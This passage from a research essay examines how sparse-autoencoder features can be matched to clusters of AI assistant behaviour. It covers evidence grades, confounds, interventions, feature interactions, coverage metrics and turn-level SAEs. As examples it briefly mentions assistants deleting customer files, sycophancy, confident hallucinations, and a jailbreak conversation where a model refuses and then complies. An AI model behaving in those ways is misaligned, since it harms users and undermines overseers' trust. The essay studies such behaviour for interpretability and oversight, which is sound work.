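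SAEs may also be the wrong method for behaviours that a provider has already named. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a position paper, argues that SAEs are useful for finding unknown concepts despite their weak results at detecting and steering known ones. If that is right, failing to find a feature that matches a familiar behaviour is weaker evidence of a gap in the SAE's dictionary than the third step implies.

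The last step is to conclude from a failed search that the dictionary lacks the relevant features, but a search can miss features that the dictionary contains. The provider can instead claim only that this dictionary, searched in this way, did not account for the cluster. It can also test the search on a behaviour that it has deliberately trained into a model and whose features it already knows.

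The search can also overstate how many clusters the features account for. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some of the weights held at or near random values, so that training could not freely learn the features' directions or the texts that activate them. These SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones on standard tests, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 at picking out known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits. A provider should therefore also run its matching procedure on a partly random SAE. If that SAE matches 60% of the clusters, an 80% match rate for the real one is much weaker evidence that its learned features account for the behaviours.

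### Four grades of account

There are at least four things a provider could mean by saying that a feature accounts for a behaviour:

- Grade one: the feature is active more often in the cluster's conversations than in others.
- Grade two: the feature predicts which conversations belong to the cluster in a held-out set, one that nobody used to choose the feature.
- Grade three: changing the feature's strength changes how often the behaviour occurs.
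- Grade four: researchers can trace a mechanism from the input through the feature to the output, and tests on the real model confirm it.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar division using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, in which evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. They apply it to refusals. On the bottom rung, if a layer's activations correlate with refusing, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be read off from that layer, but not that the layer produces it. On the middle rung, if changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the researcher may conclude that this intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that it reveals *the* refusal mechanism. The top rung concerns single cases, such as whether a given change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered. The first two grades above are on the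 bottom rung, and the third is on the middle one.

### A lift of 8.3 that disappears

Suppose the provider takes 10,000 conversations, of which 200 belong to the cluster "abandons a task after repeated errors". A certain feature fires, meaning that its strength passes a chosen threshold, in 180 of those 200 and in 900 of the other 9,800. Writing $C$ for membership of the cluster and $F$ for firing,

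$$\text{recall} = P(F \mid C) = \frac{180}{200} = 0.90$$

$$\text{precision} = P(C \mid F) = \frac{180}{1{,}080} \approx 0.17$$

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(C)} \approx \frac{0.167}{0.02} \approx 8.3$$

A conversation in which the feature fires is 8.3 times as likely as average to be an abandoned task, which easily meets grade one. But five in six conversations in which it fires are not abandoned tasks, so the feature would make a poor alarm.

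All of these numbers depend on the threshold. Raising it never increases recall, but usually increases precision if the feature is at all related to the behaviour. Strong activations are also easier to interpret. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a test in which the researchers looked at five short texts at a time and tried to spot the one that did not activate a given feature. They succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their success rate was 78% when the other four texts came from the feature's strongest activations.

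Now suppose that 1,200 of the 10,000 conversations involve failing tests, that all the abandoned sessions are among them, and that the feature never fires anywhere else:

| Conversations | In the cluster | Of these, feature fires | Outside the cluster | Of these, feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With failing tests | 200 | 180 | 1,000 | 900 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | 8,800 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 180 | 9,800 | 900 |

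Among conversations with failing tests, the feature fires in 90% of the abandoned sessions and in 90% of the rest. Its precision there is still 0.17, but this equals the share of sessions that were abandoned (200 out of 1,200), so the lift is 1. The feature apparently responds to failing tests, perhaps to the error messages. Once the provider knows that tests are failing, the feature doesn't help it predict whether the model will give up.

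Controlling for too much can hide a real link between a feature and a behaviour. This could happen if the provider compared only sessions that end with an apology, because the apology is part of the behaviour it wants to explain. The provider can more safely match conversations on the user's request and on what happened before the behaviour began.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, built a similar comparison into one of the closest existing attempts to go from a group of outputs to features. They asked three small models introspective questions, such as what fascinates them, and procedural ones, such as how to make tomato soup. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, often answered the introspective questions with a narrow set of words such as "consciousness" and "existence". The researchers put 1,633 answers containing these words in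 one pool, 367 introspective answers without them in a second, and 1,994 procedural answers in a third. They then ranked features by how much stronger they were on average in the first pool than in each of the others:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{d_i^{(1,2)} + d_i^{(1,3)}}{2}$$

where $d_i^{(1,2)}$ is the difference in feature $i$'s mean strength between the first and second pools, and $d_i^{(1,3)}$ is the difference between the first and third. Both are standardised across all the features in the dictionary, which puts them on a common scale. The second pool controls for topic, because its answers respond to the same kind of question without showing the behaviour. However, the score averages the two comparisons, so a feature that differs greatly between introspection and soup can rank highly even if it differs only a little between the two kinds of introspective answer. For a provider's clusters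 it would be stricter to require a minimum difference in each.

Matching on topic does not remove every confound. Ma, Liang and colleagues compared features on texts with and without step-by-step reasoning, and took the 100 features that best separated them in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In the main experiments, the average difference in these features' strength between the two kinds of text was 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But inserting a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature into ordinary text was enough to noticeably activate between 45% and 90% of the features. For 248 of the remaining features, the researchers used a language model to look for ordinary texts that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that did not. It found such counterexamples for all 248. Many of the features were responding to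 phrases such as "Let's break down". The differences in strength were therefore not enough to identify a reasoning feature, although the standard is strict and Ma, Liang and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread over many features.

### Where each grade can fail to reach the next

A feature can reach grade one by luck, especially in a small cluster. A feature that fires in 10% of all conversations has a 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, chance of firing in all five members of a five-conversation cluster. If a dictionary held a million such features and they fired independently, about ten would have perfect recall by chance. None of them would be likely to do well on new conversations.

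*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) is a small study that stops at grade one. It picks two SAE features for each class of philosophical statement and shows their activity on the same few prompts it used to pick them. The paper rightly calls them correlational candidates. Some also closely follow the overall size of the activation, so they may not respond to the content of the statements at all.

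To guard against luck, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled the answers between pools 200 times and compared the real differences with the largest ones the shuffles produced. They also resampled the answers 500 times to see which features stayed near the top. Grade two still requires a held-out set, and the result depends on where that set comes from. The error-message feature would again have a lift of about 8 on new conversations from the same mix of topics, but it would predict nothing for a customer whose sessions all involve failing tests.

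A feature can predict a behaviour almost perfectly without causing it. For example, a feature that fires on the words of the polite summary at the end of an abandoned session would find new members of the cluster with high recall and precision. By the time it fires, though, the model has already stopped working on the code, so suppressing the feature might change the summary's wording but would be unlikely to make the model try again.

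*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two scores for 90 SAEs trained on three models. The first is how accurately a language model could predict, from descriptions of an SAE's features, which texts would activate them. The second is how well amplifying the features brought the described concepts into the studied model's answers without spoiling the answers. The scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.30, which means they put roughly 65% of the pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation fell to about zero when the researchers chose the features whose amplification most changed the model's next-word probabilities. The study tests how well feature activations can be predicted, rather than how well they predict behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about behaviour clusters. But it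 also suggests that a provider still needs to test a feature by intervening on it, even if the feature looks well understood.

Researchers can intervene on a feature by suppressing it, to see whether the behaviour depends on it, or by amplifying it, to see whether that is enough to produce the behaviour. Either way, they need to compare the effect with that of a similar change elsewhere. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Liu and Deng set features to zero and measured the change in the score of the word each feature seemed to promote. For each one, they also removed another feature of matched size that was active at the same position. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

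These features had an obvious link to particular words, and only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed the test for such a link. Liu and Deng suggest that many others affect the model's internal processing, for example by changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Such a feature could be essential to a behaviour without having a label that anyone would think to compare with the cluster's name.

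Strong interventions can also change a behaviour by breaking the model. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strongly amplified one Qwen feature, the philosophical vocabulary almost disappeared, but 89% of the outputs were word loops or nonsense. A coding assistant broken in this way would also stop writing polite farewells, so the provider should check that it still writes sensible code. The provider should also test many of the cluster's conversations because, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out, the same intervention can have different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of the intended one.

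Even a clean intervention can leave the mechanism unknown. Gemma-2-2B, one of the other models in the steering study, has a feature that is strongest on statements such as "as a language model, I don't have feelings". Suppressing it lowered the disclaimer rate from 97% to 61%, but the model also began to write as "we" in all 36 of its answers, up from about 6%, and the text remained fluent. Changing the feature changes the behaviour, so it reaches grade three. A reader of the feature's label would expect fewer disclaimers but not the switch to "we", and the experiment doesn't show which later parts of the model produce either effect. In a related Qwen case, both suppressing and amplifying the feature made disclaimers rarer.

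A traced mechanism would fill that gap, provided the tracing includes interventions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, warns that most of these methods compute associations, which can be read as causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Researchers also need to test an attribution graph on the real model, as they did by swapping features in the Dallas example. Even a tested graph describes only one prompt. If the provider fully traced one abandoned session, it would understand that session but would still need the counts from the 10,000 conversations to know whether the other 199 work the same way.

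A link can also pass a higher grade without passing a lower one. Amplifying a feature may cause a behaviour even though the feature is rarely active when the behaviour occurs naturally. The link would then pass grade three but not grade one, and the provider would know how to cause the behaviour but not why it appears in the logs. It seems best for a crosswalk to record every grade a link has passed, not only the highest.

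### Accounts that need several features

All these tests can miss a behaviour that depends on a group of features. Suppose the assistant gives up if either feature A or feature B is active, and both are active in a given session. Removing A changes nothing, because B is enough, and removing B changes nothing either. A provider testing one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both would stop the behaviour. Let $g$ be 1 if the model gives up and 0 if it doesn't. The interaction between the two is

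$$g(A,B) - g(A) - g(B) + g(\varnothing) = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$$

where the brackets list the features that remain. If the effects of A and B simply added up, this would be zero.

In October 2026, Ma, Mei and Sala, in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how large such interactions are in practice. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and one token. They removed the contributions of different subsets, left the rest of the activation as it was, and let the model continue. For each subset they recorded one number, usually how much higher the model scored the right next word than a wrong one. There are 65,536 subsets of 16 features, so they sampled 384, fitted simple formulas to the results from 256 of them, and tested the formulas on the other 128.

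The additive formula gives each feature a fixed effect, and the pairwise formula adds a term for every pair:

$$a_1(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i, \qquad a_2(S) = a_1(S) + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} \theta_{ij}$$

where $S$ is the set of features that remain and the researchers fit the coefficients separately for each formula. The SAE additivity residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that the best formula of a given order leaves unexplained:

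$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\mathbb{E}_S\left[(g(S) - a_r(S))^2\right]}{\text{Var}_S\left[g(S)\right]}$$

The main tests covered three models and six behaviours, giving 18 settings. The behaviours were small tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject or recalling a fact. In the typical prompt, the additive formula left only 1.5 to 8.2% of the variation unexplained, depending on the setting. The pairwise formula was still better in all 18 settings, and raised the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the unseen subsets from 0.978 to 0.996. The extra coefficients alone don't explain the improvement, because adding the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms helped less.

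The learned features also had smaller residuals than random rotations of them within the same space, again in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residuals were 0.02 for the learned features and 0.12 for the rotations. This gives some support to the third step of the coverage argument, since it suggests that SAE directions are relatively simple units for describing combined effects.

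The effects were much less additive when the researchers steered a model with several features at once. They took 16 features that earlier work had used to steer Llama-3.1 8B, switched them on in 1,024 combinations and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The additive formula left 64% of the variation unexplained. The pairwise formula reduced that to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. A provider that wants to change a behaviour with several features therefore has to test that specific combination.

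Features can leave a small residual without accounting for the behaviour, because the residual is a share of only the variation that the 16 features produce, which might be very little. For example, all 16 could barely affect whether the model gives up, and their small effects could still add up perfectly. The study also measured single next-word choices, which are very different from behaviour over a coding session of 20,000 tokens.

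Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that three Qwen features interact in longer text. Suppressing any one of them at a moderate strength left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three sometimes produced text that kept its format and had meaningless codes in place of ingredients and steps. A strict detector found these codes in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the activations equally far in random directions. Suppressing five other sets of three features produced the codes in none of 360 outputs, although it damaged the text in other ways. The effect therefore depends on these particular features, but it is far too rare to give a complete account of the model's behaviour.

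Allowing groups of features also makes false matches more likely. With several million features to choose from, a provider could almost certainly find some combination that picks out its 200 abandoned sessions from the other 9,800. A group should count as a match only if it stays within a small size limit set in advance and also picks out abandoned sessions among new conversations.

### Coverage by count, traffic and severity

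Once the provider has fixed a test, let $m_i$ be 1 if cluster $i$ has a match that passes it and 0 if not. Let $t_i$ be the number of conversations in the cluster and $s_i$ the harm that one of them does on average. For $n$ clusters,

$$C_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i, \qquad C_{\text{traffic}} = \frac{\sum_i t_i m_i}{\sum_i t_i}, \qquad C_{\text{severity}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i m_i}{\sum_i s_i t_i}$$

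Suppose eight of ten clusters have matching features, and the other two together hold 1% of the traffic. Coverage is 80% by count and 99% by traffic. Suppose also that the two unmatched clusters consist of sessions in which the assistant deletes a customer's files, and the provider judges each one 100 times as harmful as an average session in the other eight. Coverage by severity is then 99 / (99 + 100), or about 50%.

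Coverage by count best measures how much of the list researchers can explain, but it changes whenever someone splits or merges a cluster. Coverage by traffic is less sensitive to splitting, at least when all parts of a split cluster keep their match, but it can be high merely because a few common behaviours are easy to explain. It will also be too high unless researchers count conversations outside every cluster as unmatched. Coverage by severity is closest to what a safety team needs, but the harm scores are judgements, and different judgements could easily change the result by tens of percentage points.

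Each coverage figure should also be reported with its grade. If one of the eight matches were the error-message feature, coverage by count would be 80% at grade one with no control for topic and 70% after comparing conversations on the same topic. It might be 20% at grade three and zero at grade four. Traffic coverage counts a whole cluster as explained even if the feature fires in only 90% of its conversations. Multiplying each $m_i$ by the recall of its match would correct for that.

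### Why reconstruction error measures something else

Coverage is different from the share of activation variance that an SAE reconstructs, which SAE developers already report as a percentage. That share mostly reflects whatever is large and frequent in the activations, so a behaviour that appears in 2% of conversations and depends on a small part of each activation hardly affects it.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that an SAE can explain almost all the variance in a model's activations and still miss much of what the model represents. In some models, a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Everything else the model represents then shares the remaining 0.1%, so an SAE that misses a third of this loses only about 0.03 percentage points of total variance explained. The paper reports an SAE dictionary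 that explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that one direction unexplained.

Even without such extremes, an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A provider's dictionary is therefore probably weakest for its rarest clusters, and the reconstruction score would not show this.

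Ma, Mei and Sala also compared six SAEs at the same point in a small Gemma model. An SAE's reconstruction error on a prompt was almost uncorrelated (−0.11 to 0.03) with how well the additive formula predicted the combined effects of its features.

A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a retrained SAE would find the same features. In the models with enormous activations, Delisle and Tan trained separate SAEs and found that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one had no counterpart in the other, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 reappeared. Without a correction like this, a provider could match a cluster to an important feature, retrain the SAE with an equally good reconstruction score, and find that the feature was gone.

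## Features fire on tokens, behaviours span whole turns

In the worked example with a lift of 8.3, a feature either fired in a conversation or did not. But an SAE computes feature strengths for each token, and with 100 active features per token, a coding session of 20,000 tokens produces two million positive strengths at a single layer. Behaviours can span a whole turn. If an assistant states confidently that the largest prime number below 100 is 119, the token "119" is wrong only as an answer to that question, and the reply sounds confident partly because it never hedges. To compare such a behaviour with features, researchers can combine the strengths over a turn or train an SAE on whole turns.

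### Pooling

Pooling turns a feature's strengths on the $T$ tokens of a turn into one number. The usual choices are the sum, the mean and the maximum:

$$S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x_t), \qquad \bar{f}_i = \frac{S_i}{T}, \qquad M_i = \max_{t} f_i(x_t)$$

Three made-up features in a turn of 200 tokens show what each rule keeps and loses:

| Strength of the feature | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
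| 0.1 on every token | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 on one token | 20 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 20 on ten tokens | 200 | 1 | 20 |

The first two patterns have the same sum and the same mean, so neither measure distinguishes them. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) points out this limitation for the mean. The maximum differs between those two patterns but is the same for the last two. A warm tone might produce the first pattern, and a single mention of a software library the second. If the provider ranks features by their maximum, the tone feature will rank far below the library feature.

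The sum also grows with turn length. Ma, Liang and colleagues used the maximum in their study of reasoning features partly because it is less sensitive to length and repetitions of the same cue. But a longer text still gives a feature more chances to fire by accident. If a feature fires at random on one token in 1,000, it will fire somewhere in about 18% of 200-token turns and in almost every 20,000-token session.

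Averages, by contrast, can miss a brief signal in a long text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers that read a model's activations to detect harmful content. When that content fills only a small part of a long context, a weighted average dilutes the signal, so one proposed design uses only the highest-scoring token. Another takes the average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. That might be a good compromise for the coding assistant, because a polite farewell lasts a sentence or two and a stray spike on one token would count for less.

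No pooling rule is best for every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested how well pooled activations reveal environmental, social and governance content in text. Taking the maximum worked best for the social and governance tasks, but the last token's activation, which can draw on all the tokens before it, worked better for the environmental task. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) describes a variant for SAEs that keeps only the $N$ strongest features on each token before summing. This removes many of the weak activations, which feature labels tend to fit worst.

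Researchers also have to decide whether to pool before or after they extract features. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the two orders in networks that detect false statements by language models. When the researchers pooled by taking the mean, the order changed the standard accuracy score by at most 0.2 points. Taking the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings when they pooled raw activations, but better in all twelve when they first transformed each token separately. Averaging is therefore probably the better way to pool raw activations.

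### SAEs trained on whole turns

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trained an SAE on such averages. For a turn $T$ with $|T|$ tokens, it learns to rebuild

$$\bar{x}_T = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

from a few features, which each have one strength for the whole turn. The researchers used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters, and took its activations about 70% of the way through the layers. Their text was the assistant turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They gave the turn-averaged SAE 32,768 features, of which about 128 are active in each turn, and trained an ordinary per-token SAE of the same size for comparison. The turn-averaged SAE learned from about 1.58 million turns, which it saw three times, and the per-token SAE from 266 million tokens. An average assistant turn in their held-out data had 168 tokens, so the per-token SAE would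 describe it with about 21,500 positive strengths instead of 128.

Averaging activations before the encoder can give a very different result from averaging the per-token strengths. Suppose a feature's initial encoder value is 10 on one token and −1 on the other 99. The encoder turns negative values into zero, so the strengths are 10 and 99 zeros, with a mean of 0.1. If the researchers average the activations first, the encoder value is −0.89 and the feature is inactive. Features for particular words therefore tend to disappear, which leaves more of the dictionary for properties that persist across a turn.

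In the best-known example from this work, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of the correct 88. The strongest per-token features concern digits, place values and number sequences, and none has a label about errors. But two of the turn-averaged features are labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts".

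The second label nearly describes the confidence trap from Potts and Sudhof's list of failures. But these labels come from example texts, and language models often get digit puzzles wrong. If nearly every digit puzzle in the data has a wrong answer, a feature that responds to the puzzle will have only wrong answers among its strongest examples. One control would be to give the model the same exchange with 88 in place of 95. If the first feature stays equally strong, it represents the kind of puzzle, and its label shouldn't include "incorrect".

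The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are older than Qwen-2.5, so Qwen was processing answers that other models had written. A feature might activate on a mistake in another model's answer but not when Qwen makes the same mistake itself. A provider that wants to detect its own model's confident errors needs a feature that activates when that model makes them.

In other examples, the two kinds of features differed in the topic and style they picked up. In an outline for a blog post on car safety, the turn-averaged features picked up the subject of cars and the references to regulation, and the per-token features missed both. The researchers also tried documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as an average training turn. For a paper on rendering grass in computer graphics, the turn-averaged list included computer graphics, which the per-token list lacked, although it also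 included tips for video games. This is encouraging for identifying what long coding sessions are about. The researchers chose all of these examples by hand, and chose the short ones for their contrast, so the examples can't show how often turn-averaged features do better.

A nested SAE combines the two approaches. Its 16,384 inner features must account for the turn's average, and its 16,384 outer features help rebuild the individual tokens. It still computes feature strengths on every token, so researchers have to pool them. In the digit puzzle, the nested SAE also produced a label about incorrect answers. This suggests that training on the turn's average helped reveal the error, though the same doubt remains about what the feature responds to.

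### Identifying a turn and describing it

The researchers then compared five sets of features on 2,000 held-out turns: the turn-averaged features, and the per-token and nested features, each pooled by sum and by maximum. In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the labels of a turn's active features and had to pick the matching text out of ten.

For the other tests, Claude first summarised each turn under 24 headings, such as topic, tone, certainty and intent. Sonnet then chose which of two feature lists described the turn more completely. It also ranked all five lists together. As a check that needed no judge, the researchers used text embeddings to measure how close the feature labels were to the summary's entries.

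| Features | Right text out of ten | Pairwise wins for completeness | Average rank (1 is best) | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

Der and colleagues call the second kind of result "coverage", which measures how fully a list of features describes one turn. Coverage is unrelated to the share of behaviour clusters that have a matching feature, so a dictionary could describe every turn quite fully and still have no feature that corresponds to giving up.

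The two best sets of features swap ranks between the tests because the tests measure different things. A text is easiest to recognise among ten random ones by its most unusual detail, and ranking features by their maximum activation puts such details at the top. A feature for the name of a rare chemical may identify a turn immediately, but it adds very little to a summary of tone, structure and intent. Averaging the activations moves that feature down the ranking and keeps the features that describe the turn as a whole.

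Completeness of description is the more useful of the two for a crosswalk. The sessions in the cluster "abandons a task after repeated errors" share that behaviour but differ in almost everything else, so anyone matching the cluster to a feature has to ignore the details that would identify a single session. They can only make the match if the list of features includes the behaviour.

A list of features that describes a turn completely isn't enough, because the provider has to distinguish abandoned sessions from other sessions with failing tests, which are much harder to tell apart than ten random chats. A complete list can also consist of features so general that they fire in a large share of all turns. A feature that fires in one turn in five can't have a lift above 5 for any cluster. A better test for a crosswalk would be to show the judge ten clusters, including several that share a task,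 and ask which one a new session belongs to.

The researchers made one direct attempt to connect features with behaviours. They instructed Qwen either to show or to avoid a trait such as sycophancy, and ranked the features by how much stronger they were in the answers meant to show the trait. Both SAEs produced some relevant features. For sycophancy, the turn-averaged list included compliments and flattery, although friendly farewells ranked first. For hallucination, the top turn-averaged feature was 45 times as strong when Qwen was making things up, but its label was "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events". Either the label is wrong or the feature responds to something that both situations have in common. The provider would need to look at the answers before entering the feature in a crosswalk.

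The evidence that turn-averaged features have an advantage in completeness is decent, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. Their average win rate of 87.9% includes comparisons with nested features using maximum pooling, which lost almost every time. Against per-token features with maximum pooling, turn-averaged features won 79.7% of the time, and in a short account of the work, the researchers put the advantage over per-token features at 77%. The embedding check also ranks turn-averaged features first, but its other rankings differ from the judge's. Summed nested features move from fourth to second, and per-token features with maximum pooling fall from second to last.

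The judge's results changed sharply when the researchers prefilled the start of its answer, a common way to get a fixed format. With Sonnet as the judge, the turn-averaged features won only 49.1% of comparisons with prefilling, which is what guessing would give, and 83.1% in the same check without it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, they won 82.7% with prefilling and 62.7% without it. The researchers concluded that Sonnet is unreliable when its answer is prefilled. They may be right, since three of the four results favour the turn-averaged features, but a provider shouldn't rely on a figure that can move by 20 points or more depending on whether the answer is prefilled.

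The design may also favour turn-level features, because Sonnet chose the 24 headings and nearly all of them concern the turn as a whole. A language model also wrote the feature labels, with different prompts for the two kinds of SAE. The results all come from one fairly small model and a dictionary of 32,768 features, a thousandth of the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Attribution between turns

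Token-level attribution graphs become unmanageable for long sessions. With 128 active features per token at each of four layers, a 20,000-token session gives about ten million nodes. If the session has 40 turns, using one node per feature per turn instead reduces the total to about 20,000.

The researchers built such turn-level graphs with SAEs at four layers of Qwen. They trained these on both sides of the conversation, because SAEs trained only on assistant turns had reconstructed the users' turns much less accurately. The edge from feature $A$ in one turn to feature $B$ in the same or a later turn has the weight

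$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\left(\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t\right)$$

Here $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the strength of $A$ at token $t$, and $\hat{d}_A$ is its decoder direction scaled to length 1. The gradient $g_t$ estimates how much a small change in the activation at token $t$ would change $B$'s average value over its own turn, measured before the threshold that decides whether $B$ is active. For turn-averaged features, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the same at every token. The formula also works for per-token and nested features, whose strengths vary within the turn.

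In a first test, the researchers wrote a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and eight questions that each called for one of those instructions. In every case, the relevant paragraph's share of the attribution was higher than for a neutral question. The increases were small, between 0.3 and 1.9 percentage points. They were about the same for all three kinds of SAE, so the smaller graphs kept this signal but didn't make it clearer.

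Their longer case study is a 14-turn conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which an assistant refuses, then complies, and finally produces repetitive nonsense. Automatic pruning reduced the turn-averaged graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. The researchers then selected a small part of it by hand, starting from the final output. They found a path back from a feature for repetitive text to one for jailbreak prompts, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they used per-token features instead, they found no feature for adversarial prompts, and the path led to chemical names and JSON.

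This example is the closest to the abandoned coding sessions because the behaviour develops over many turns. The turn-averaged path is much more coherent, but that alone is weak evidence, since the researchers selected the nodes by hand and could see the labels. Qwen is again reading another model's words, so even if the graph shows how Qwen comes to expect nonsense at the end of this conversation, the original model could have broken down for a different reason.

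To check the edges more systematically, the researchers intervened on Qwen in 300 held-out conversations of two, four or six turns. They selected the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. For each edge, they pushed the activations along the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature. Across three kinds of SAE, this made 36,000 interventions. In every graph, the target feature changed in the predicted direction at least 95% of the time.

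The predicted effect sizes were less reliable. Per-token features had the best rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, nested features had the best linear correlation, and turn-averaged features were weaker on both. All the correlations fell as conversations became longer, and the longest in this test had fewer than half as many turns as the case study. The interventions measured effects on other features, so they show that one feature influences another inside Qwen, but not that either changes what Qwen writes.

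Turn-averaged features also left more of the computation unexplained. The researchers used two measures from the earlier work on single prompts. Graph completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or the original tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the input's influence on the output that passes only through features. Nested features scored highest on both measures at every conversation length, followed by per-token features and then turn-averaged ones. Both scores rose with conversation length, and the researchers don't know why.

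The nested SAE did best here, even though it reconstructed individual tokens slightly less accurately than the per-token SAE and its descriptions of turns were among the worst. A provider might therefore use turn-averaged features to find candidates for a cluster and nested features to trace how the behaviour arises. It would then have to link the two dictionaries to each other as well as to the clusters.

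### Other ways to learn longer-lasting features

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, extended the idea from turns to arbitrary chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They trained several SAEs on activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a newer model without chat training, using the same billion tokens of general text. One version reconstructs a chunk's average activation, as the turn-averaged SAE does for a turn. The researchers sampled 1,000 random features from each SAE and used a language model to examine ten texts that strongly activated each feature. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of its texts shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. Of the sampled features, 34.8% were high-level in the chunk-average SAE, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary SAE. This is better evidence than the hand-picked turns because the features were sampled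 at random.

They also looked for features that detect backtracking, when a writer drops one plan and tries another. They tested the chosen features on passages with cue words such as "wait" removed. The chunk-average feature still detected 66% of the passages, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. Ma, Liang and colleagues had found that many supposed reasoning features respond to cue words, and this result suggests that training on single tokens is part of the reason.

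Averaging did not help when Wang and colleagues compared scientific papers by their features. Under the chunk-average SAE, 66.6% of a paper's nearest neighbours came from the same field, compared with 66.7% under an ordinary SAE. A second version, which has to predict the average activation of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, raised this to 70.6%. That version favours whatever two neighbouring passages have in common, which is usually the topic. An assistant gives up only once, at the end of a session, so knowing that it gave up would do little to help predict the passage before. The model also processes each chunk without the preceding text, so a fifth failed attempt may look the same as a first.

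*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) deals with that last problem by giving the encoder a reasoning step and all the steps before it. The decoder also uses the earlier steps to rebuild the new step's text, so the features only have to represent what the step adds. If a provider treated each attempt at a bug as a step, such features might distinguish a new idea from a repetition.

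Temporal SAEs keep the strengths on individual tokens but train some of the features to change slowly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and trained the other 80% to capture what those leave out. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, they add the loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\left(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\right)}$$

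and a matching term with the two tokens' roles reversed. Here $z_t^{(i)}$ holds the high-level strengths on the current token of pair $i$, and $s$ is the cosine similarity. The loss is small when a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it and differ from those in other texts. Without the second condition, the SAE could simply keep the same features active everywhere.

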